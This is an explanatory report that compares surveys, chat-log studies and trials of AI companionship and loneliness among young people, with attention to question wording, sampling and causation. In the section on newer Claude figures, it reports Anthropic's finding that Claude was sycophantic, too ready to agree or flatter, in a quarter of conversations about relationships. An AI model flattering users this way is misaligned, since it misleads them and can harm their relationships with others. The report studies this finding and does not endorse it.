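| Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab | 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | May to August 2026 | Ever used AI for companionship | 33 percent |
| Bickham and colleagues | Chatbot users aged 13 to 17: 1,010 in the US, 928 in Brazil, 1,076 in France | November and December 2025 | Use chatbots to socialise "often" or "almost always" | US 30 or 31 percent, Brazil 34, France 13 or 14 (two charts differ slightly) |
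| Young Life | 7,105 people aged 13 to 24 in 11 countries | Probably 2025 | Report using an AI companion | 35 percent |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 4,031 US adults who use the internet | May 2026 | Used AI for any of seven purposes in the past six months | 27 percent |
| Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation | US adults aged 18 to 28 | 2026 | Have used AI as a friend | 23 percent, secondhand |
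| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | April and May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72 percent |

### Once or often

In Common Sense Media's survey, the share of teenagers counted as using AI companions depends heavily on how much use is required. The Christian Post's *72 percent of teens are using AI companions as advocates raise concern* reports that 72 percent of the teenagers had used one at least once and half did so regularly. About a third had used one for social interaction and relationships, which included friendship, romance, emotional support and practising conversations.

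Gallup's 33 percent apparently includes anyone who had ever used AI for company. The Digital Wellness Lab asks teenagers how often they use chatbots to "Socialize (e.g., interact for companionship)", with five answers from "never" to "almost always", and Bickham and colleagues count only the top two. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for company and answers "sometimes" would count in Gallup's total but not in the Lab's.

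The Lab's report doesn't give the number of teenagers who chose "rarely" or "sometimes". If another 20 percent of the Americans did, half of the American teenagers would have used a chatbot for company at some point. "Often" is also vague, since it could mean every night to one teenager and twice a month to another.

### A companion or companionship

Asking people whether they use AI companions measures use of a product, which can miss people who use other AI for companionship. In the Elon survey, 83 percent of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8 percent had used Character.AI. Those Character.AI users were about 2 percent of all internet-using adults, so counting only them would have missed nearly all of the 27 percent who were companion users.

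Teenagers may not distinguish companions from other chatbots the way researchers do. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 64 percent of American teenagers were using AI chatbots as of October 2025. About five months earlier, Common Sense Media had found that 72 percent had used AI companions. Since an AI companion is a kind of chatbot, the figure for companions shouldn't be higher than the figure for all chatbots.

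Some of the 72 percent may have tried a companion once and stopped, and the two samples differed. But many teenagers probably also counted ordinary assistants as companions. Robb's slides list Meta's AI on Instagram and WhatsApp as a companion, and many teenagers use those apps throughout the day to message their friends.

Other researchers combine the two categories. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026) reports that 67 percent of American children aged 9 to 17 had used "an AI chatbot or companion". That figure includes children who have only asked ChatGPT about volcanoes, so it is of little use for measuring companionship.

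Young Life's definition is less clear. When it released its results, its *Resources* (2026) page listed the full report as "coming soon". The page quotes a young man in Zimbabwe who "trained" his AI and had deep conversations with it when he was at his lowest. He might have used a companion app or given ChatGPT instructions about how to talk to him.

The Lab's questionnaire has separate questions about AI companions, which it defines as chatbots with distinct personalities designed to simulate a conversation with another person. The report leaves out the results, which would be worth publishing because the same teenagers also said how often they used any chatbot for company. The Lab could therefore show how many use a general-purpose assistant this way without ever having tried a companion app.

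### What people mean by a friend

The Elon researchers asked the same 1,000 companion users twice whether AI was like a friend. In one question, respondents could describe AI as just a tool, as mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, or as "somewhat like a friend or confidante". 17 percent chose the last answer. But 31 percent said yes when the researchers asked them directly whether they considered AI a friend.

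The answers presumably differed because of the questions' wording, since respondents answered them only a few minutes apart. The earlier question included a middle answer for people who enjoy chatting with a tool, and 38 percent chose it. Questions about loneliness produced a similar gap. From a list of ways they had used AI, 20 percent selected the one about loneliness, but 38 percent agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone".

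In the Lab's survey, 38 percent of the American teenagers, 48 percent of the Brazilians and 21 percent of the French agreed that chatbots "can serve as a friend". This is an opinion about chatbots in general, so a girl who uses one only for chemistry might agree because one seems to serve as a friend to her cousin.

The Up and Up's *Nearly half of high schoolers have had a relationship with AI or know someone who has* uses the loosest wording. The newsletter reports that 19 percent had had a romantic relationship with AI or knew someone who had. If only 2 percent of students had been in one, and each student would hear about it if any of ten others had, about 20 percent would say yes, ten times the share who had been in one themselves.

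### Advice, entertainment and bad days

Most of the Elon survey's companion users qualified in more than one way. Of these users, 66 percent had used AI to entertain themselves, 38 percent for personal advice, 32 percent to discuss their feelings and 29 percent to share thoughts and experiences. Smaller shares had used it when lonely (20 percent), to role-play situations (17 percent) or for romantic chat (9 percent). By this definition, someone who asks ChatGPT for funny poems to entertain themselves is an AI companion user.

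If the researchers had not counted entertainment, at least 38 percent of the companion users would still have qualified because they had asked for personal advice. The overall figure would then have been between 10 and 27 percent of internet-using adults.

Only about 5 percent of internet-using adults use AI when lonely, the item closest to companionship as Gallup describes it. The figure for adults under 30 would be about 9 percent if companion users in that age group use AI when lonely at the same rate as all companion users under 45. That is far below Gallup's 33 percent, although the age groups differ and people can want company without feeling lonely.

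The Jed Foundation, an American suicide prevention charity, used an even broader category. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 young people the charity surveyed, aged 9 to 17, used AI for schoolwork and also turned to it for company or at difficult moments, such as when they felt lonely or overwhelmed. That description seems to include people who want practical help, such as a 17-year-old in the same article who asks a chatbot to prioritise her tasks when she is overwhelmed.

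The charity's sample is also unusual. According to The Jed Foundation's *JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence* (2026), the students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programme. Schools that sign up with a suicide prevention charity may have more distressed students than others, or may pay more attention to them.

Counting advice as well as emotional support doesn't always produce a high figure. Hopelab cites another Pew result, that 12 percent of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and a Rithm Project survey in which 18 percent used AI for personal and relational support. In New Zealand, the online safety organisation Netsafe (2026) found that 30 percent of young people had used AI for advice or emotional support, but that young people had been slower to take up AI companions.

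Pew's figure may be low partly because its question used the word "emotional", which would discourage a teenager who had only asked AI how to reply to a friend's text from answering yes. Pew also usually recruits its panels through random sampling, while many of the other surveys rely on people who sign up online.

### How two surveys can both find "a third"

The Lab's percentages leave out teenagers who had never used a chatbot. The 30 percent who often socialise with chatbots would be about 19 percent of all American teenagers if 64 percent have used one, or about 23 percent if three-quarters have.

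This can hide a large difference. In an invented group of 1,000 teenagers, 700 have used a chatbot, 330 have used one for company at least once, and 220 do so often. Gallup's method gives 330 out of 1,000, or 33 percent, while the Lab's gives 220 out of 700, or 31 percent. News reports could describe both as "about a third", even though the first group is 50 percent larger than the second.

Young Life's survey, like Gallup's, covers young people in many countries whether or not they use AI, but the countries are mostly different, which weakens the support that its 35 percent gives Gallup's 33. Of the 12 Gallup countries named in the press, only Argentina, the United Kingdom and the United States are also in Young Life's survey, where they provide about 41 percent of the respondents. Another 26 percent come from five African countries: Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe.

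Young Life also surveyed younger teenagers, and 45 percent of those aged 13 to 15 reported using an AI companion. If its respondents were spread evenly by age, a quarter were 13 to 15, and the rate among those aged 16 to 24 would be about 32 percent. That is even closer to Gallup's 33 percent, but the match could still be a coincidence, since Young Life asked about using an AI companion and Gallup asked about ever having used AI for company.

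The two surveys may also weight countries differently. Gallup's figure is apparently a median across countries, but if Young Life pooled its respondents, the United States (1,672 respondents) would count almost five times as much as Zimbabwe (341).

Percentages of users can also be mistaken for percentages of everyone. Christian Today reports that 60 percent of AI companion users in Young Life's survey felt more comfortable sharing problems with AI than with friends and family. That 60 percent amounts to 21 percent of all respondents. Christian Daily International, a Christian news site, says these users found AI easier to confide in than *some* friends or relatives, which is a much weaker claim because most people have a relative they wouldn't confide in.

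### Patterns that appear in more than one survey

In the surveys, frequent AI users are more likely to use it for company. In the Elon survey, 66 percent of daily users qualified as companion users, compared with 49 percent of those who used AI a few times a week and 35 percent of those who used it a few times a month. The 66 percent is higher than the 50 percent attributed to Gallup's daily users, as expected, since Elon defines companion users more broadly.

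American boys and men also seem to use AI for company more than girls and women do. In the Lab's survey, 39 percent of American teenage boys and 24 percent of American teenage girls often socialised with chatbots. Elon's figures were 30 percent for men and 24 percent for women. The Lab found nearly all of its statistically significant gender differences in the United States, so this gap may not exist in Gallup's other countries.

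Young Life's figures suggest that younger teenagers use AI companions most, but in the Elon survey adults aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to use them (38 percent) as those aged 18 to 29 (36 percent). AI companionship may therefore not be a distinctively Gen Z habit, at least in the United States.

The Lab's results also support the earlier estimate that two countries can have similar rates of companionship even if one has far more daily AI users. In Brazil, 46 percent of the teenagers used chatbots daily, compared with 36 percent in the United States, but the gap in frequent socialising was only 3 or 4 points, which could be due to chance. France was much lower on both measures.

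The samples make the three countries hard to compare, though. In Brazil, 56 percent of the teenagers surveyed went to private schools, while most students there attend public ones. Teenagers in France and Brazil needed a parent's consent to take part, but those in the United States could consent for themselves. Teenagers whose parents know about the survey may be less willing to admit that they use a chatbot for company.

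Some of the American answers are hard to believe. The Lab reports that 46 percent of daily users and 18 percent of less frequent users agreed that they thought of their chatbot as a real person. Those who agreed make up about 29 percent of the American teenagers who had used a chatbot in the past three months. Also, 4.4 percent said they attended a private boarding school, several times the true share. Some respondents may have been joking or answering without reading the questions, which could inflate the companionship figure too.

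Just as Gallup linked AI use with loneliness, the Jed Foundation found that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, told NPR that the data don't establish a causal link. In the Lab's survey, 57 percent of American daily users thought their chatbot made them feel less lonely, compared with 27 percent of less frequent users, but this may be because people who find chatbots comforting use them more.

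### The sponsors' interests

Google sponsored the Lab's survey, which covers Google's chatbot, Gemini, among others. The questionnaire includes a disclosure to participants that the lead researcher, David Bickham, had received consulting fees from the company. The report describes learning as one of the most promising uses of AI and encourages developers to "lean into" it, which Google would presumably welcome. But it also includes results that are unflattering to chatbots, such as the 49 percent of American daily users who felt the need to consult one before making decisions. The Lab says it designed, analysed and reported the research independently.

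Common Sense Media has the opposite interest. It supports legislation to ban AI companions for minors, and 72 percent is a stronger argument for urgent action than a third would be. It may not have chosen the question for this reason, but readers should be wary of how broad the figure is.

Young Life is a Christian organisation whose volunteers befriend teenagers, with a mission to introduce them to Jesus Christ. Its president, Newt Crenshaw, concluded from the study that young people want "trusted, consistent adults". Young Life recruits such adults, so it was likely to emphasise this finding, but the finding may well be right. Gallup also found that young people with a trusted adult outside the family rated their lives higher.

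Elon's researchers aren't selling a chatbot or promoting a ban, but they do have an interest in discovering something new. Their report calls companion users "harbingers of the future", a strong claim about a group that includes people who used AI only to amuse themselves.

### Has AI companionship become more common?

These surveys can't show whether AI companionship is rising or falling, even when compared with each other. Common Sense Media's 72 percent in 2025 isn't comparable with Gallup's 33 percent in 2026 because the surveys covered different countries and ages and counted different things. Gallup's two 2026 surveys, which found 23 and 33 percent, also differed in whom they covered. One covered Americans aged 18 to 28, and the other covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

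The best match is between Common Sense Media's survey in spring 2025 and the Lab's American sample at the end of that year, since both covered 13- to 17-year-olds. About a third had used AI companions for social purposes in the earlier survey, and about 30 percent often socialised with chatbots in the later one. These figures suggest little change, but converting the Lab's figure to a share of all American teenagers gives about 19 to 23 percent, which suggests a decline. The surveys asked different questions, which could easily explain either result.

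According to NPR, a 2026 Common Sense Media survey found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used "an AI chatbot or companion". That category includes ordinary homework help, so the figure doesn't show how many children used AI for companionship.

Young Life's *Inside the Great Rewiring* compares its results with an earlier survey and reports that the average number of close relationships fell from 5.3 to 4.4 in two years. "Real people are disappearing from teenagers' lives," it concludes. The surveys can't show whether AI companions contributed to the decline, because Young Life first asked about AI in the latest one. Nobody knows how many of the earlier respondents had an AI companion, or whether those who have one now lost more friends than those who don't.

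Bickham and colleagues make one claim about change, that teenagers' discomfort with AI "may be fading". In their survey, 29 percent of American teenagers found chatbots creepy, compared with 35 percent in the Lab's 2024 report and 44 percent in a 2025 report from another organisation. Those figures rise before they fall, so they don't show a steady decline. The latest survey also left out teenagers who had never used a chatbot, some of whom may have avoided chatbots because they found them creepy.

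Researchers could measure a trend by asking the same question of a similar sample a year or two later. Young Life could do this in its next survey if it keeps the wording and the mix of countries the same.

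## What records of real chatbot use show

Judging by their messages, people seldom use ChatGPT or Claude for company, but most conversations on Character.AI involve some kind of companionship. Both results depend on which messages researchers or their software classify as companionship.

### What people type into ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study written mostly by OpenAI researchers, found that 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Another 0.4 percent were games and role-play, which could include ChatGPT pretending to be someone's girlfriend, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

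David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on the study, explains the method in his newsletter, forklightning. The researchers had the AI model GPT-5 assign each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. They checked the model's choices against people's on a separate set of conversations.

GPT-5 could assign only one topic to each message, and none of the topics matches companionship exactly. The 1.9 percent probably includes a student asking how to apologise to her flatmate, which Gallup would call advice, and it may leave out a man who chats about football every night because he likes the company.

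The figure contradicts a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Deming points out that the article relied on posts from online forums such as Reddit. People are presumably more likely to post about using a chatbot for support during a divorce than for help with a cover letter.

According to OpenAI's *Data download*, the researchers drew one random message from each conversation in their sample, so a conversation of 200 messages counted the same as a conversation of two. This could make companionship look rarer than it is. If conversations about relationships were three times as long as others, they would make up 1.9 percent of conversations but about 5.5 percent of messages.

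The sample also left out many people like those Gallup surveyed. Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT* reports that the sample included only logged-in adults who hadn't opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. If Gallup's respondents were spread evenly by age, three in eight were under 18. People who confide in ChatGPT may also be more likely to opt out.

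Young adults, at least, are well represented, since people under 26 sent half of the messages. Even if they had sent every message about relationships, such messages would make up only 3.8 percent of their total.

### A third of users, 2 percent of messages

That is still far below Gallup's 33 percent, but the two figures can both be true, as the earlier example shows. If 100 people each send 100 messages, and 33 of them each send six of those messages for company, then 198 of the 10,000 messages, or about 2 percent, are for company.

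The same 198 messages could come from two people or from 99, so the share of messages is almost no help in estimating how many people use ChatGPT for company.

If ten of the 33 also sent 300 messages each to a character on the companion app Character.AI, companionship would account for 3,198 of the group's 13,000 messages, or 25 percent. It would still account for 2 percent of the messages in ChatGPT's records.

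A small share can also be a lot of messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 percent is about 47 million.

OpenAI has published one figure that counts people. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that 0.15 percent of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, which is at least 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. This measure is much stricter than Gallup's, since a single conversation about a bad date would hardly count as heightened attachment.

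*Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, likewise cautions that emotional use may not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) describes a similar study of about 4.5 million conversations. The company classed 2.9 percent as "affective", meaning people had come with an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were requests for coaching or advice about other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

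Anthropic used its own software to classify the conversations without showing them to its researchers. The company first removed conversations that looked like writing work, such as stories and fictional dialogue, and kept roleplay only if the user sent at least four messages.

The low figure is partly due to Claude being for adults only and Anthropic training it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, which gives people who want an AI partner good reason to use another product. Such roleplay made up less than 0.1 percent of conversations.

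Labelling whole conversations can also miss how people come to use AI for company. In longer exchanges, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship the user hadn't come for. Anthropic didn't analyse the data by user, so its figures can't show whether the companionship conversations came from thousands of people who tried it once or from a much smaller number who used it repeatedly, like Vera, the woman in Tait's article.

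Anthropic tried to measure whether people's mood improved by comparing the first three and last three messages a user sent in a conversation. The tone usually became slightly more positive. This is weak evidence that Claude helps, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because people tend to begin by describing a problem. A girl who opens with "everyone in my year hates me" and closes with "ok thanks, night" sounds more cheerful at the end, but she may be just as lonely the next morning.

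### Newer figures

OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September 2026. The charts group messages into broad topics, so they don't directly update the 1.9 percent figure. OpenAI also changed its sampling to give every message an equal chance of selection, which can change a topic's share even if people's behavior doesn't.

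Work messages made up a steadily falling share of consumer ChatGPT use between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). This shift towards personal use doesn't show that companionship is growing, because personal use also includes recipes, homework and holiday plans.

If messages about relationships and personal reflection had stayed at 1.9 percent of the total in the year after June 2024, their number would still have grown almost sixfold, because total traffic grew that much. Work messages grew by a factor of 3.4 and other messages by a factor of eight.

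Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the newest comparable figure for Claude. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6 percent of those asked for personal guidance. Guidance includes questions about careers, health and money, so this doesn't mean emotional use has doubled since the earlier study, which found 2.9 percent. Only 12 percent of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7 percent of the 639,000, were about relationships.

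Those conversations may still affect friendships. Anthropic judged Claude to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or flatter, in 25 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of guidance conversations overall. It reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, halved the rate for relationships in a deliberately difficult test. If a user gives one side of an argument and the chatbot agrees that the friend is to blame, the two friends could be less likely to reconcile, even if the user would never call the chatbot a companion.

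Anthropic also found that 22 percent of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. The rest may have had other support without mentioning it. The company notes that transcripts don't show whom people would have asked if Claude hadn't been there. Researchers would need to know that to tell whether AI replaces friends.

### The Character.AI study

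*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to connecting what people typed with how they felt. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026.

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 qualified and 1,131 completed the survey. About 42 percent were aged 18 to 25.

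For an extra $20, 237 participants also donated chat records. These came to 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 100 messages per session.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways and got very different results. When participants had to choose one main purpose for using the chatbots, 11.8 percent chose the social or relational option. When they described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words, 51 percent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9 percent had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

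None of these figures is simply the true one. According to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the second question asked for a few keywords and offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, which may have suggested "friend" and "partner" to people. The 92.9 percent is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 47.8 percent of those who hadn't chosen companionship as their main purpose had such a conversation. Both could be true only if at least 86 percent of donors had chosen companionship.

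Fiction is a bigger problem, because roleplay may be counted as emotional support. The software found emotional and social support in 80.3 percent of the donated sessions and romantic or intimate roleplay in 68 percent. One example of emotional support in the supplement is a user seeking the strength to "carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a character in a fantasy story than someone asking for help with their own life. Anthropic removed story writing before counting, while the Stanford researchers kept roleplay in, so their figures would differ even if people used the two products in the same way.

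### Companionship and wellbeing

Participants also rated six statements about their wellbeing on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

People who used the chatbots for companionship had lower scores, whichever of the three measures the researchers used:

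| How the researchers identified companionship | Difference in wellbeing on the 7-point scale | Was the gap wider among more intensive users? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's main purpose | 0.48 points lower | Yes |
| Participant's own description | 0.32 points lower | No evidence |
| Share of donated sessions | 0.27 points lower for each standard deviation | No evidence |

A standard deviation measures how much people differ, so in the last row it is a fairly typical difference between people in how much of their chatting was for companionship. The 0.48-point gap in the first row is about as large as the gap between single participants and those in relationships.

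These comparisons are between people who used the chatbots equally intensively. When the researchers accounted for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity of use, the first gap fell to 0.22 points. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect how many close friends and relatives people had, but the change in method makes it hard to say how much.

Intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. This may be weak evidence that chatbots help, because the intensity scale measures more than time spent. It also includes items on whether people feel proud of using chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, so people who tend to agree with any positive statement could score high on both intensity and wellbeing. The association also disappeared in the smaller group that donated chats.

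Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, wellbeing was almost unrelated to intensity of use. Among everyone else, a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity went with wellbeing 0.30 points higher. The researchers' estimate for companionship users was 0.31 points less than that, or about zero. The wellbeing gap between the two groups widened with intensity only because heavier users with other purposes were doing better.

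Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, those more willing to confide in them had slightly higher wellbeing, by 0.08 points per standard deviation. Among companionship users, those more willing to confide had lower wellbeing, by about 0.30 points. The companionship result is tentative because it depends on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main purpose, and the researchers found no clear sign of it when they used participants' own descriptions instead. The questions also measured how comfortable people felt confiding in a chatbot, rather than how much they confided, and shy people might find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person even if they rarely confide in it.

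The subject still deserves attention because, of the conversations where people revealed the most about themselves, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. One user asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

### People with few close friends

News coverage of the study emphasised people with few friends. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that heavy use among people with smaller social networks was correlated with poor wellbeing, most strongly among those who mainly wanted companionship.

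The final paper doesn't support this. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer had lower wellbeing, were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and were more willing to confide in them. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the link between using chatbots for companionship and wellbeing was stronger for people with fewer confidants, and a further test suggested that any difference was too small to matter.

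The result for intensity goes against Stanford's account. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity was associated with wellbeing about 0.36 points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points higher among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues emphasise another implication of this result, that having close friends made less difference to the wellbeing of intensive chatbot users, perhaps because chatbots weaken the benefits of friendship. Lonely people might equally get more out of chatbots, or people with few friends who enjoy chatbots might be more cheerful to begin with, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

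Stanford's article also says that people "felt more lonely after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. The researchers asked about loneliness only once, as one of the six wellbeing statements, so they couldn't have observed anyone becoming lonelier.

### What the study adds to a survey of young people

Like the Elon survey, the Character.AI study shows how much the wording of a question matters. If Gallup had asked whether companionship was young people's main reason for using AI, the result would almost certainly have been far below 33 percent.

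The records also suggest that researchers should ask what people talk about with chatbots as well as how often they use them. Someone who spends two hours a night on fantasy role-play may have little in common with someone who spends two hours talking about childhood trauma, although both could say they use AI for company.

Everyone in the Character.AI study used the app. The study compared people who used it for companionship with people who used it mostly for fun or other reasons, so the results can't show whether users are worse off than people who don't use the app. Gallup compared AI companionship users with everyone else, including those who had never tried a chatbot.

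They also exclude anyone under 18. Teenagers may respond differently, and what they can do on the app has changed. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that Character.AI is limiting teenagers to two hours a day, banning open-ended chats and phasing out their access. A 16-year-old in Gallup's survey who talked to an AI for company in summer 2026 may have had to use another chatbot or lie about her age.

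The donated chats aren't a random sample of conversations either. People with lower wellbeing and those more willing to confide were more likely to donate. Donors could also choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. The researchers corrected for some differences between donors and others, including age and relationship status, but not for wellbeing or willingness to confide.

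Some survey answers look doubtful too. One participant, asked how chatbots had improved their own life, replied, "Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants". That reads as if it was pasted from a chatbot, though a few such answers wouldn't overturn the results.

### Why chat records don't settle cause

The donated chats span months or years, but the researchers measured wellbeing only once, so all four explanations for the link between loneliness and AI companionship remain possible. Zhang and colleagues largely acknowledge this when they say their data can't establish cause.

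Chatbots may have affected participants' loneliness differently. One said that talking to the chatbots "does ease my loneliness", while another said they had stopped making friends because of the chatbots and become very lonely.

PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that followed people over time and found initial evidence of a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots for company and then become lonelier. In another of the study's analyses, however, people who increased their chatbot use did not go on to feel less socially connected. The researchers called their analyses exploratory and urged caution about drawing strong conclusions.

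## What controlled experiments show

People often feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. But none of the trials lasting two weeks or longer found a clear reduction in loneliness compared with a control group, and the largest found that people became lonelier.

### What random assignment adds

In a randomised trial, a computer picks at random who uses AI, which removes the selection effect found in surveys. If 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely and a random half of the 1,000 get a chatbot, each half will start with about 150 lonely people, and rarely fewer than 136 or more than 164. If the halves differ by much more than 28 lonely people at the end of the trial, the chatbot is probably the cause.

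The comparison group matters as much as random assignment. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and their loneliness declined. That decline is hard to interpret on its own, because people may join such a programme when they are unusually lonely, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway.

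Participants also don't always follow instructions. Researchers normally still count those who don't in the group the computer assigned them to. Leaving them out could bring back the selection effect, because the loneliest participants might find it hardest to give up a chatbot.

Even in a good trial, participants know whether they are using a chatbot. Those who expect two weeks without ChatGPT to help them may report feeling better whether or not it did.

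### Two weeks without AI assistants

The 625 participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial lived in the United States and used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers assigned 306 of them to the two-week break from AI assistants and 319 to the one-day break. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

During the trial, the two-week group was less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. In a ranking of 100 participants from least to most lonely, a drop of that size would move someone from 50th place to about 46th.

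That is a small change. Loneliness questionnaires often have eight questions with four possible answers each. Based on how much adults' scores varied in another trial, a fall of 0.10 is equivalent to six in ten people changing one of their eight answers by one step, for example from "often" to "sometimes". The p-value means that if the longer break had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100.

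Two weeks after the trial ended, the coefficient was −0.16 (p = 0.02), which would move the person in 50th place to about 44th. Judging by the p-values, the plausible range is about −0.19 to −0.01 for the first result and −0.30 to −0.03 for the second. These ranges overlap so much that the benefit could have grown, stayed the same or shrunk. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey.

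People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported. The average difference in time spent socialising over the two weeks could have been due to chance (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups clearly widened as the days passed. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42 percent of the two-week group described an improvement and another 42 percent described little or no change. The group's mood and general wellbeing did not noticeably improve.

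Some of the other results are hard to explain. Daily use made no difference to how much people benefited from stopping, though people who used AI for hours a day should have benefited most if it takes time away from friends. Those who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more. By the follow-up, ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups, so people were apparently less lonely even though many had gone back to the chatbot. They may have kept up the habit of asking a brother or a colleague for help. They may also have been inclined to report a benefit after earning $80 for two weeks of effort, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group.

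The trial's main weakness is that more people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent). If the people who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who stayed would make the group look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting for differences between those who left and those who stayed, but they could correct only for differences they had measured.

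For the Gallup finding, the bigger limitation is that participants used AI mainly for tasks. About a fifth had never used it socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

### Relief after a single conversation

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one experiment, participants talked to different versions of a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, a version designed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly. A version that was helpful, warm and empathetic reduced it most, about as much as talking to another person did.

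Everyone in this comparison spent 15 minutes typing to a machine, so simply having something to do can't explain why the warm version worked better. The result also suggests that the chatbot's manner matters, which makes it harder to apply the results for one product to another.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a paper on why people become attached to AI, adds that the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. In another of the studies, people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it again relieved their loneliness.

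De Freitas and colleagues make the cautious claim, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that AI companions can reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", at least over a day and a week. For this report, the main weakness is that how someone feels just after a pleasant chat is a poor guide to how lonely they will be a month later.

### Texting a chatbot or another student

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada ran the trial whose participants were closest in age to Gallup's. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a caring AI "friend" called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before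 the trial and on day 15.

Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted another student and by about 2 percent among those who used the chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. On the common 20-question version of the scale, which runs from 20 to 80, a student who began at 45 would drop about 4 points after texting another student and about 1 point after using the chatbot.

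The journal writers also became about 2 percent less lonely. SecurityLab's article on the Gallup report omits this, so its readers could think the chatbot helped a little. Since writing a sentence a day in a journal did just as well, the new students may have become less lonely just because they got to know people over the two weeks.

Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to return that empathy when their partner was a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people may feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, since they didn't assign anyone to a partner who needed no support.

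*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out two weaknesses. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, so they weren't quite strangers, and it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first seems more serious, because a student who has met her partner might see him again in the canteen, and they could become friends. That can't happen with Sam. This is arguably a real difference between chatbots and people rather than a flaw in the trial, but it means that texting may not explain the whole effect.

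The trial was also small, with about 99 students per group. A difference in final scores would have to be at least about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant, or somewhat less after accounting for starting scores. Sam could have reduced or increased loneliness by as much as Zhao and colleagues' 0.10 without the researchers being able to detect it.

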